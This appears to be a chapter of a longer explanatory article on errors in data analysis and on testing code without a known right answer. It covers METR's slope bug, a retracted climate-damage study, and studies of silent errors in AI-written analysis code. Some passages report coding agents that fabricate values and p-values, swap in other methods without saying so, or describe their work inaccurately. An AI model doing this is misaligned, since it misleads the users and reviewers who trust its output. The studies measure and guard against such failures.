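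Small errors in the centre of a forecast can also have a large effect on its tails. With the correct standard deviation, moving the median from 400 to 440 doubles the chance of needing more than 500 beds, from 13% to 26%. The chance of needing more than 600 nearly triples, from 2.1% to 6.1%. Hospitals, banks and flood planners care most about the tails, which are also the hardest part to check against experience because extreme outcomes are rare.

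### METR's penalty on the slope

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had to correct an error in one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. The measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled human would need. METR has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. It runs each model on each task several times and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

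probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

METR meant to choose the h and β that best fit the results. Its code instead maximised

10 × (a measure of fit) − β².

The extra term penalises steep curves. Statisticians often add such penalties on purpose to stop a model from fitting noise, a technique called regularisation. But METR had no good reason to pull the slope towards zero, and removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, according to the log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

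The penalty made every curve a little too shallow, which made the horizons of strong models too long and those of weak models too short. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so the data mainly fix the upper part of its curve. From there, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, the data mainly fix the lower part of the curve, and a shallower curve rises to 50% at a shorter task length.

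Suppose a hypothetical strong model succeeds at 70% of two-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, its horizon is 2 × (0.7/0.3) hours, or 4 hours 40 minutes. If the slope falls to 0.9 and the curve still passes through 70% at two hours, the horizon becomes 2 × (0.7/0.3)^(1/0.9) hours, or 5 hours 8 minutes, an increase of 10%. For a weak model that succeeds at 30% of two-minute tasks, the same change of slope shortens the horizon from 51 seconds to 47.

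The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the longest at the time, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* had estimated that horizons were doubling about every 131 days. At that pace, a 20% fall equals about six weeks of progress.

METR's confidence intervals are much wider than this. Before the correction, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Lowering the estimate by 20% gives 256 minutes, well inside the interval. But the interval does not account for mistakes in the code. METR calculates it by repeatedly resampling tasks and attempts and fitting the curve to each sample. Every fit included the same penalty, so the error shifted the interval too.

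Many defensible modelling choices make as much difference as the error did, or more:

| Change to the calculation | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty (the correction) | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
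| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Drawing a different set of tasks | Often up to a factor of 2 in either direction |

METR also reports that the curve it uses can give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. When an analyst edited the results so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts that a strong model will almost always succeed at very short tasks, so a few failures on them make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the estimated horizon just as the penalty did. Removing those failures allowed the curve to be steeper, which shortened the horizon.

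METR was right to fix the penalty even though it was small compared with the uncertainty. An interval shows how much the result might vary with the tasks, and readers should not have to allow for bugs as well. But the table suggests that the choice of tasks and curve matters more than the bug for estimating how long a task Opus 4.6 can do. Most of the alternatives METR tried lower the recent horizons, so the effects of these choices don't cancel out either. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

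### Uzbekistan and the cost of climate change

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published a study in *Nature* on how weather affects economic growth. Using regional data from 83 countries, they projected that climate change would leave world income in 2050 about 19% lower than it would otherwise be. With high emissions, the loss would reach 62% by 2100. The US government, the World Bank and other institutions used the study in financial planning.

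The large loss made some economists suspicious. Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University told Jacob (2025), in *Major climate-GDP study under review after facing challenge*, "our eyebrows went up because most people think that 20 percent" is already very big. This fits Ferman and Finamor's hypothesis, since an error that produced a loss of 20% by 2100 might have attracted much less attention. But one peer reviewer who found the results hard to believe because they were so large still eventually approved the paper.

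Hsiang and his colleagues Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan repeated the analysis, leaving out one country at a time. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, most omissions made little difference, but leaving out Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100. The data showed Uzbekistan's GDP falling by almost 90% in 2000 and rising by more than 90% in some regions in 2010. In World Bank figures, the country's annual growth over the past 40 years ranged from −0.2% to 7.7%.

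PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the apparent collapse in 2000 to a change of data source. The figures for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports, and the researchers had converted them at market exchange rates when they should have used purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. The figures from 2000 onwards came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency. The mismatch between the two series looked like an economic collapse.

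A small country could have this much influence because, in a regression, an observation moves the fitted line more the further it lies from the average. If the weather is equally unusual in both cases, a 90% fall in GDP has about thirty times the influence of a 3% fall. The model then applied the fitted relationship to the whole world and accumulated the effects over decades, which compounded the error.

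Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, identified a separate problem. The original analysis understated the uncertainty because it did not properly account for similarities between neighbouring regions. These regions tend to have similar weather and economic fortunes, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated regions.

Kotz and colleagues accepted both criticisms and revised the study. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth rates calculated across a change of data source, added a control for long-term economic trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The central estimate for 2050 fell only from 18.8% to 17.4%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. PIK adds that leaving out Uzbekistan now gives an estimate within that range.

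Hsiang objected that Kotz and colleagues had changed the method to preserve the answer. The published figures do not settle the argument, because neither isolates the effect of the error. Correcting only the Uzbek figures would isolate it, but the 6% estimate leaves out all of Uzbekistan's data, including the valid data, and the 17.4% estimate combines the correction with new modelling choices. The additional controls may well be improvements, but Kotz and colleagues chose them after seeing the critics' much lower estimate, and it is hard to know whether they would have done so otherwise.

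*Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. According to the retraction notice, quoted by Retraction Watch, the changes were "too substantial for a correction". In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the institute and the researchers took full responsibility and said they would submit a new version for peer review.

By then the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, had used the study's formula for economic damage in its long-term climate scenarios. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account when they applied those scenarios, and promised an updated method in the next set, due at the end of 2026. Its scenarios for the costs of moving to a low-carbon economy were mostly unaffected, but the error did affect one that included the damage estimates.

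## What goes wrong in AI-written analysis code

Coding agents make data-handling mistakes like the one behind Uzbekistan's false collapse, and several research groups tried to count them in 2026. The work is slow because someone has to know the right answer to every task. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 AI-written programs that crashed or did not compile. It left out programs that ran but gave a wrong output, because classifying those means working out what each program should have done.

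### How often it happens

*Fail Loudly*, published in September 2026, includes an audit of DS-STAR, an agent that answers questions about collections of data files. The researchers gave it 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks and ran it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a lighter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. On 405 of those, or 38% of all tasks, it gave a normal-looking wrong answer and reported no problem. These errors got through even though DS-STAR checks its plan against its code and results. The audit skipped answers that earned partial credit, which may contain more errors. But human experts scored only 0.768 out of 1 on one of the benchmarks, so the tasks are hard, and some of the reference answers may be debatable.

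*Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026) reports almost the same rate in a very different field. An Earth system model simulates the climate together with land, rivers and oceans, and scientists write scripts to analyse its output. Six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, each wrote four scripts for each of seven such tasks. Of the 168 scripts, 9 were right, 27 were silently wrong, 21 gave visibly absurd or useless output, and 111 crashed.

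Zhou and colleagues then sent each crashed script back to its model with the error message, up to three times. Of the 61 scripts that then finished, 6 were right, 16 were visibly wrong and 39 were silently wrong. This raised the total number of silent errors from 27 to 66, or 39% of all scripts. Silent errors outnumbered right answers by more than six to one among the repaired scripts, whereas the invented repair loop described earlier produced three right answers for every silent error. A script that crashes while reading dates may also calculate an average wrongly further down, and that mistake affects the output only after the crash is fixed.

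The 5% success rate on first attempts probably understates what a coding agent can do. The models had only a written description of the files, whereas an agent would be able to open them. The grading was also strict, because a script counted as right only if its numbers matched the reference bit for bit. In the journal's public review of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, a referee asked whether harmless rounding differences might have counted as silent failures. Rounding can't explain most of them, since Zhou and colleagues traced 24 of the original 27 to mistakes in units, weighting or method.

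*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) tests newer models as agents that repair or extend existing scientific software. Each of its 119 tasks has some tests that the agent can see and others that it cannot. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, scored 96.64% on the visible tests but passed every hidden test on only 47.90% of tasks, compared with 40.34% for GPT-5.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed every visible test on every task but failed at least one hidden test on 69 of them, so a user who relied on the visible tests would have accepted all 69. Requiring a model to pass every hidden test is a strict standard, though, and Claude Opus 5 passed about 75% of them on average. Stronger models have come out since.

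The most favorable figures come from *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, July 2026), a study of survey data. Rules on personal data often forbid researchers from sending records to an outside company, so the team tested eight open-weight models, which can run on a researcher's own machine. The models wrote R code to prepare 102 variables from a study that has followed young people in England since they were 14. The team compared each variable, cell by cell, with a version prepared by experienced researchers. A categorical variable passed if at least 95% of its cells matched, and a numerical one had to match almost exactly. The pass rate was 86.2% of the variables produced by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, and 55.1% of those produced by Ministral 3 14B, the worst model that produced any output.

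| Source | AI model | Unit counted | Wrong without a visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fail Loudly* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Analysis tasks | 38% |
| Zhou and colleagues, first attempt | Six models | Scripts | 16% |
| Zhou and colleagues, after repairs | Six models | Scripts | 39% |
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Software repairs | 58% |
| Nixon and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | Prepared variables | 14% |

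These percentages are not directly comparable, because preparing a variable is a much smaller task than repairing an 80,000-line program. A mismatch can also have causes other than the agent's errors. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) sorted 420 published claims that agents had failed to reproduce by cause. Problems with the data accounted for 251 of them and vague descriptions of the analysis for 47. Only 48 came from the agents' own errors, such as selecting the wrong patients or dividing by the wrong population.

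### From a missing value to a wrong conclusion

More than half of Gemma's errors involved missing values. When Nixon and colleagues left missing values out of the comparison, the share of Gemma's variables that passed rose from 86.2% to 94.4%.

Ministral's handling of income shows how much damage one such error can do. The survey uses negative codes for missing answers, and −1 means the question did not apply. Ministral's script recorded these people's income as 1, which is a real income band. The 99s in the admissions script posed the same problem, but here the AI created the false value itself. The script gave no warning, and the variable looked normal.

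Nixon and colleagues then ran the same simple regressions on the correct data and on Ministral's. In the correct data, people who had been in paid work at 19 had incomes £38.64 lower at 32 than the rest (95% interval £12.20 to £64.20 lower). One wrong code hid this difference in Ministral's data, where the same group's incomes were £10.60 higher and the interval included zero. The same error made the income gap between white and Black African respondents seem clear, raising the estimate from an uncertain £54 to £165.

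The data from Gemma gave the same coefficients as the correct data in all six regressions. That is encouraging, but the regressions used only a handful of the 102 variables, and no model ever fully completed the housing tenure task.

### Six kinds of error

Selecting the wrong rows was the most common kind of silent error in *Fail Loudly*, affecting 17.6% of the answers that DS-STAR delivered. A small example comes from Zhou and colleagues, who asked for data from "1985–1989". One model, o4-mini, repeatedly gave the years as a list of two. In Python the difference looks like this:

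`data[data.year.isin([1985, 1989])]`

`data[data.year.between(1985, 1989)]`

The first line keeps two years and the second keeps five. An agent's description of its work may not reveal such a mistake. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a case in which trial accounts were excluded according to the agent's explanation but included in its query.

Joins go wrong in two directions, by losing rows and by multiplying them. DS-STAR had to put two top-five rankings side by side, and combined them without saying which row went with which. In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, that amounts to

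`SELECT * FROM ranking_a, ranking_b`

which pairs every row of one table with every row of the other and returns 25 rows. Losing rows is even easier. In pandas, the most widely used Python library for tables, `cases.merge(regions, on="region")` discards every row without a match unless the programmer asks for something else.

A program can also select the right rows and compute the wrong quantity. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, audited agents that they run themselves for Earth science and catalogued 28 incidents. One agent had to estimate future climate change and in effect wrote

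`change = model_future - observed_past`

where the standard method subtracts the same model's simulation of the past. If a model runs 1 degree too warm and projects 2 degrees of warming, the agent's line gives 3. Both datasets were correct, and the mistake came to light only in review. Background knowledge helps with this kind of error. Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested an agent on astrophysics problems and found that its score rose from about 0 to 0.85 when it received the relevant domain context. Even then, its main failure was code that ran and computed the wrong thing.

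Some errors come from defaults that nobody chose. Suppose a site normally has 20 cases a day and the table correctly marks one day of the week as missing. In pandas, `week.sum()` skips the gap and returns 120, as if there had been no cases that day. In R, `sum(week)` returns a missing value, which the analyst has to deal with. Written instructions can settle many such points in advance. When Nixon and colleagues replaced their detailed instructions with brief ones, the share of all required variables that Gemma got right fell from 85.9% to 61.4%. Some of that drop reflects reasonable choices that differed from the researchers'.

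Invented and fallback values are the most alarming kind of error, though apparently an uncommon one. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) classes such invention as rare, but describes an agent that was combining the results of published feeding trials and could not read the tables in one of them. The agent assumed a typical weight gain for the control group, calculated the other figures from that, and reported effect sizes with p-values. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) also found agents fabricating output when they had to reproduce physics papers from the text alone. The best agent scored 92% for producing the required files and 21% for the accuracy of the numbers in them.

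A fallback needs no invention. A script may contain

`try: cases = load(today)`

`except FileNotFoundError: cases = load(yesterday)`

and will then produce a normal-looking forecast from old data. Whether anyone notices can depend on how often the fallback runs. In one of the Earth system scripts it supplied identical rainfall for five of six river basins, including the Amazon and the much drier Orange. Had it affected only one basin, the chart might well have passed.

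Finally, an agent may replace the proper method with a simpler one. In Zhou and colleagues' test, several models used interpolation to transfer data from a fine grid to a coarse one, although the task required preserving the total. For example, if four small cells have rainfall of 8, 0, 0 and 0, the large cell that covers them should get the average, 2. Interpolation estimates the value at the midpoint, between the second and third cells, and gives 0. If the storm moves one cell to the right, the average is still 2 but interpolation gives 4. The two methods give similar results on a smooth map, so a quick look may not show which one the script used.

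Agents do not always disclose that they have substituted one method for another. A biostatistician writing for Boston University in 2026 described building a system to extract statistics from published papers. The AI had replaced established methods with its own approach, based on a web search, and the biostatistician discovered this only by reading the code. Colleagues could not review the software engineering either, so they spot-checked the output.

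### Stopping instead of falling back

A program can expose many of these errors by stopping as soon as something differs from what its author expects. Agents tend to write code that keeps running instead, and Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents*, a guide from a cancer research centre in Seattle, explains why. A web server should keep running whatever its users send it, so good code in most settings handles errors silently, and agents have learned to write that way. The guide includes a standing rule for agents against silent fallbacks. For instance, if the code cannot find a model by name, it must stop and report the problem rather than use the first model available. The guide also recommends reading the documentation for facts that should hold in the data, such as the number of records, and having the program check them on every run. It gives no measurements of how reliably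 agents follow its instructions.

Stopping the code when a check fails turns a silent error into a crash, which is less useful if an agent then repairs the code. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, most of the crashes that the models repaired became silent errors. An agent can get past a failed check by fixing the data or by deleting the check. The check therefore has to be outside the code that the agent may edit, and it has to run again after every repair.

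*Fail Loudly* describes RADAR, a system that works this way. The agent submits each query or calculation as a separate request with named inputs. RADAR records the columns and number of rows in each result and uses them to check the next request. If RADAR has already listed every value in the country column and found only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects a request for "United States" rows and shows the agent the list. It does not reject a value merely because a preview of the table lacks it. It also rejects a join like the one that produced 25 rows, unless the agent states how the rows match or states that every combination is intended.

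On the same 1,054 tasks and with the same AI model, RADAR made 289 silent errors and DS-STAR made 405, a difference of 29%. RADAR also left fewer tasks without an answer (24, against 84 for DS-STAR), so it did not reduce silent errors by answering less often. It made 377 silent errors with its checks switched off, and 409 with the checks on but without showing the agent relevant extracts from the files at the start. Looking at the data properly seems to matter at least as much as checking the operations.

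The checks worked much better on some errors than on others. Faulty transformations, which include bad joins, fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%. Errors in row selection and scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%, and made up more than half of the remaining errors. Software can detect that a join has no matching condition, but not whether "customers" should include people on a free trial, because that depends on what the question means.

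The same team built RADAR and classified the errors, which is a reason for some caution. The team also tested RADAR with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on one of the three benchmarks. RADAR scored 0.738, against 0.610 for the best of six rivals, so it still helped with a better model. The paper reports only scores for that comparison, not a new count of silent errors.

### Restricting agents to vetted modules

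Zhou and colleagues went further and stopped the AI from writing analysis code at all. Their system, ESFlow, has 24 functions that experts maintain, each for a single job such as averaging over a river basin. The AI chooses the functions, fills in their settings and connects outputs to inputs. The functions already specify how to weight a coastal grid cell or convert a unit, so the AI never makes those choices.

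With these modules, 137 of 168 first attempts matched the reference, compared with 9 when the models wrote their own code. After repairs, the three strongest models succeeded in all 84 of their attempts. Only 8 first attempts were silently wrong, all from o4-mini, and the repair loop left that number unchanged. Most of these errors occurred because o4-mini listed two years instead of five. A record of row counts would have exposed that mistake, since five years of monthly data contain 60 time steps and two years contain 24.

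The comparison somewhat overstates the modules' advantage. The referee who asked about rounding also asked whether the models writing free-form code could use the same functions. If they could not, the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of having ready-made code from the benefit of being confined to it. The referee also pointed out that if the reference answers came from the same functions, a mistake in one of them would appear in both the model's answer and the reference, and the answer would be marked correct. The modules also cover only the analyses that someone has thought to build. Zhou and colleagues warn that when the climate model's output format changes, an old function may keep running and return wrong numbers.

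*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports a far larger improvement. Yang added a second agent that tests AI-written simulations against classical mathematical conditions, such as whether the answer settles down as the grid becomes finer. According to the abstract, silent failures fell from 42% to 1.5% across 134 cases, but the results section gives 42% as the failure rate on 12 problems that Yang used to design the tests. Better evidence comes from 72 problems that outside scientists submitted before the system ran any of them. The success rate on those rose from 53% to 89%, a substantial gain that still left one problem in nine unsolved. Yang is the only author and works for a company, so an independent trial would be useful.

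### Two faults in the admissions script

The lost region in the admissions script is the easier of the two data faults to catch. The script can ask pandas to keep unmatched rows and label them:

`m = cases.merge(regions, on="region", how="left", validate="many_to_one", indicator=True)`

`if (m["_merge"] != "both").any(): raise ValueError("region without a match")`

"North-East" has no match in the other table, so the program stops. The `validate` setting also stops it if the other table lists a region twice, which would double that region's cases. These checks are safer than counting rows alone, because a join that loses one region and duplicates another of the same size leaves the row count unchanged.

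RADAR alone might not stop this join. The join has a proper matching condition and returns most of the data, so none of the rules described in *Fail Loudly* clearly forbids it. The agent would have to notice the missing region in the recorded output. The two lines above would also miss a region that sent no data at all, since there would be no row to match. To catch that, the script needs a list of expected regions.

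The 99s are harder to catch. They are valid whole numbers, so the code doesn't crash, no rows disappear, and the join works. A site that averages 20 cases a day and misses one day in twenty would record exactly 99 on about 18 days a year. A table of how often each value occurs would show this, but someone still has to look at the table and question the 99s.

Once the service knows what 99 means, it can put the rule in a vetted loading function that every script has to use. The function would mark every 99 as missing, including any genuine counts of 99, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two. To avoid this, the reporting system would have to use a code that can't be a real count, such as −1.

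Once the days are marked as missing, pandas skips them by default when it adds up the week, so weekly totals would be 5% too low on average instead of almost 20% too high. With `sum(min_count=7)`, pandas returns a missing total unless all seven days are present. If each day has a 5% chance of being missing, independently of the others, only about 70% of site-weeks are complete, so a service with dozens of sites would be missing some totals nearly every week. Its analysts need to agree on how to fill them, have the script report how many it filled, and decide how many are too many for a forecast.

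## Testing code when the right answer is unknown

The service wants an admissions forecast because it doesn't know how many beds it will need, so nobody can check the forecast against the correct answer. A week later the service could compare it with the actual number, but a forecast can be wrong even when the code is right. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described this difficulty in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). Testers usually assume that they have an oracle, meaning a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. Weyuker pointed out that for many programs no oracle exists, or using one would take too much work to be practical. Her plainest example is a program written to find an answer that people don't already have. Software engineers now call the lack of a usable oracle the test oracle problem.

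The problem is severe in climate modeling. The science news magazine Eos describes interviews that the researchers Proske and Melsen held with 11 people who work on ICON, a climate model developed in Germany. The developers said that testing is limited because they don't always know what a fully accurate output would look like. They test new code before adding it to the model, then mostly assume it is correct until the model behaves strangely or someone stumbles on a bug.

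Asking an expert whether the output looks right is unreliable. Kanewala and Chen, in *Metamorphic Testing*, describe a program that works out the shapes of large molecules from the way they scatter X-rays. Specialists had tested it by judging its output on selected inputs. When researchers deliberately put faults into the program, the specialists could not tell from its output that anything was wrong.

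But Weyuker also noted that a tester can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Several kinds of test rely on this. Each checks something that would have to be true if the code were correct, so a failure is strong evidence of an error, while a pass rules out only some errors. (A second, independently written program can also stand in for the missing answer, though it may share the first one's mistakes.)

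### Special cases and accounting identities

Some inputs are simple enough to work through by hand. For the admissions script, a tester could invent tidy data for which the median forecast is 400 beds and the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is exactly 0.2. The top of the 95% range then has to be

400 × e^(1.96 × 0.2) = 592,

and the script prints 433. That one calculation exposes the variance fault. A similar one would have exposed JPMorgan's formula, which halved every change in rates.

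Simple inputs leave parts of the program untested. If every site has the same number of cases every day, an average that includes future days gives the same result as one that doesn't. Tidy data also has no 99s standing for missing values and only one spelling of each region. A tester therefore needs several special cases, each with one complication added.

Accounting identities can also be checked on real data. In an epidemic model without births, deaths or migration, the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people must add up to the total population every day. Regional spending must add up to national spending. Comparing the admissions script's case totals before and after the join is the same kind of test, and it doesn't require knowing the correct total.

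An identity compares one part of a calculation with another, so it can't detect an error that affects both. The 99s inflate the case total equally before and after the join, so the totals still match. An epidemic model with twice the correct infection rate will also keep its population constant.

### Rates of convergence

Many scientific models describe continuous change, which a computer can only approximate in small steps. For each standard method, the error should shrink at a known rate as the steps get smaller, and a tester can check whether a program's error shrinks at that rate.

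Suppose an epidemic model has transmission switched off and starts with 1,000 infected people, who recover at a rate of 0.1 a day. The exact number still infected after ten days is 1,000 × e^(−1), or about 367.88. Euler's method, the simplest numerical method, assumes the rate of change at the start of each step holds throughout it. The midpoint method uses an estimate of the rate halfway through the step.

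| Length of step | Euler's method | Error | Midpoint method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 348.68 | 19.20 | 368.54 | 0.66 |
| Half a day | 358.49 | 9.39 | 368.04 | 0.16 |
| Quarter of a day | 363.23 | 4.65 | 367.92 | 0.04 |

Halving the step size roughly halves the error of Euler's method and roughly quarters that of the midpoint method. Suppose a coding agent tries to implement the midpoint method but mistakenly uses the rate at the start of each step. The code's answers would still converge to the correct ones as the step shrinks, so a test that checked only for convergence would pass it. A test that measured how fast the error shrinks would catch the mistake, because halving the step would roughly halve the error instead of quartering it.

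The test can also work without the exact answer. With Euler's method, the first halving of the step changes the result by 9.81 and the second by 4.75, a ratio close to the expected two. But if someone had mistyped the recovery rate as 0.2, the program would still have converged at the right speed, to a wrong answer of 135. Convergence tests show whether a program solves its equations properly, but someone still has to check that the equations are right.

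### Extreme inputs and the AI 2027 model

When an input is extreme enough, a tester can use common sense to predict roughly what the result should be, even if nobody knows it exactly. For instance, a forecast of admissions from a disease should be close to zero if nobody has the disease.

Readers tried this on AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI overtakes people at practically all intellectual work during 2027. An accompanying timelines model forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The model starts from METR's time horizon, here the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, and projects its growth until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder.

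One reader changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. An AI with that horizon could do nothing useful, so one would expect the forecast to move decades later. The median date moved from about 2027 to 2035, but the most likely date hardly changed.

The reason is the shape of the growth curve. The model gave 45% weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, and another 45% to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. (The remaining 10% went to slower growth.) If the first doubling takes a time t₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the last, then n doublings take

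t₁ + t₁d + t₁d² + … + t₁dⁿ⁻¹ = t₁(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d).

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so infinitely many doublings take a total of only t₁/(1 − d). With the model's central values of t₁ = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the total is 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in this formula.

Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work. This is how long each curve takes to get there, leaving out the extra speed that the model adds as AI begins to help with research:

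| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Faster curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 45 months | 234 months |

Making the AI 60 billion times worse delays the faster curve by eight months and the exponential curve by more than 13 years. The published forecast mixed the two curves, so its median moved but its peak did not.

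A physicist who writes as titotal made this one of the main points in a long critique. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project answers that the test changes one input when it should change two. The team expects doublings to get quicker because AI gets more capable, so the doubling time should depend on the horizon that AI has reached. A shorter starting horizon should therefore come with a longer first doubling.

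With the central values, starting at 15 nanoseconds means starting 35.8 doublings further back, so the first doubling should take 4.5/0.9^35.8 months, or about 16 years. The curve takes about 159 years to reach 15 minutes and continues from there as before. The reply therefore removes the absurd result. It also means that the starting horizon and the doubling time are not really separate inputs, although the program let users set them separately.

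The curve was a modelling choice rather than a coding error, so it should be debated during validation. The description specified that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and the code implemented this correctly. A second programmer working from the same description would have produced the same forecast, and the team defended the curve when critics questioned it.

The test was still useful because it showed that the forecast depended heavily on the curve and very little on how capable AI was at the start. The curve rests mostly on judgement. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, estimated how much harder it is to double the horizon at different lengths. He got a d of about 0.93 by comparing hours with weeks, and about 0.7 by comparing weeks with years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months when d is 0.93 and after 15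 months when d is 0.7.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland calls the difficulty of setting this shape one of the method's two biggest limitations, but he now gives faster-than-exponential growth about 90% of the weight. His main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. That is a decent reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it gives little indication of when that will happen.

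The same model did contain a real coding error, and running it outside its usual range exposed that too. A multiplier represents how much AI speeds up research. It starts at about 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, and a value of 1 means that AI gives no help. The code moved between the two values on a logarithmic scale, so the halfway value was

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

Lifland had meant to do this only with the part above 1, which gives

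1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

The value 3.06 doesn't reveal the error, but titotal found that running the formula backwards into the past made the multiplier fall below 1, which would mean that AI had once made researchers slower than they would have been without it. At 2024's rate of progress, this happens less than three months before the starting date. Correcting the error alone moved the median forecast nine months later. All the corrections and improvements prompted by the critics' work, plus a few of the team's own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The team admits that it would have found the bug if it had tried past dates before publishing.

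### Metamorphic relations

In 1998 T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed a more systematic way to use such expectations, which they called metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that the tester asks how the output should change when the input changes in a particular way, rather than what the output should be. A rule of this kind, such as that changing the sign of a number must not change its square, is called a metamorphic relation. A person writes the relation once, and a computer can then test it on millions of inputs without being given the right answer for any of them.

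Kanewala and Chen illustrate the method with a program that averages two million numbers. Nobody can check the average by eye, but shuffling the numbers or listing each one twice must leave it the same, apart from tiny rounding differences. The tester runs the program on the original list, then on the changed list, and compares the results.

A program that calculated the median by mistake would pass both tests, because shuffling and duplicating the numbers don't change the median either. Adding ten million to one of the numbers would expose the mistake, because the average has to rise by exactly five, while the median would usually stay the same. A good relation is one that likely mistakes would break, so it helps to think about those mistakes before choosing it.

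*How can non-technical end users effectively test their spreadsheets?*, by Poon, Kuo and colleagues, adapts the method for people who build spreadsheets without technical training or programming. Reinhart and Rogoff could have used it on theirs. Raising only Belgium's growth by eight points should raise the average of the eight high-debt countries by one point, but in their spreadsheet it would have changed nothing, because the average left Belgium out. Raising every country's growth by one point would not have revealed the error, because the average of the remaining countries would also have risen by one point.

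JPMorgan's formula, which mistakenly divided by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, is a harder case. Swapping the rates must reverse the sign of the change, and multiplying both by ten must leave it the same. The formula satisfies both relations despite the mistake. An answer that is always exactly half the correct value will pass any test that only compares such answers with each other, but one hand calculation finds the mistake.

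### Relations for the admissions script

The first relation concerns missing days. A tester changes the code for a missing day from 99 to 999, both in the data and in the setting that says which value means "missing". The forecast must not change. But the faulty script treats the codes as patients, so at the site with 20 cases a day its average jumps from 23.95 to

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 999 = 68.95.

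If the test changed the data but not the setting, a correct script that looks for 99 would fail too. Only someone who knows that 99 means "missing" would think of this relation.

Checking that case totals match before and after the join is enough to catch the lost region. A metamorphic version of this check adds 100 cases to a region and tests whether the national total rises by 100. Adding them to "North-East" leaves the total unchanged, so the tester also knows where to look.

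If admissions are proportional to cases, multiplying every count by ten should multiply the median forecast by ten. The script passes this test despite the variance fault. Its range goes from 370–433 to 3,700–4,330, which is ten times higher but still too narrow by the same proportion. To catch the fault, the tester has to change the uncertainty. If the script estimates its standard deviation from past forecast errors, doubling all those errors on the logarithmic scale should double the width of the range on that scale. The faulty script makes the range four times as wide, because doubling a standard deviation multiplies the variance by four.

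| Change to the input | Correct result | Faulty script | Fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recode missing days from 99 to 999 | No change | Average rises from 23.95 to 68.95 | Missing days |
| Add 100 cases to "North-East" | Total rises by 100 | No change | Lost region |
| Multiply all counts by ten | Median rises tenfold | Median rises tenfold | None |
| Double past errors | Range twice as wide (log scale) | Range four times as wide | Variance |

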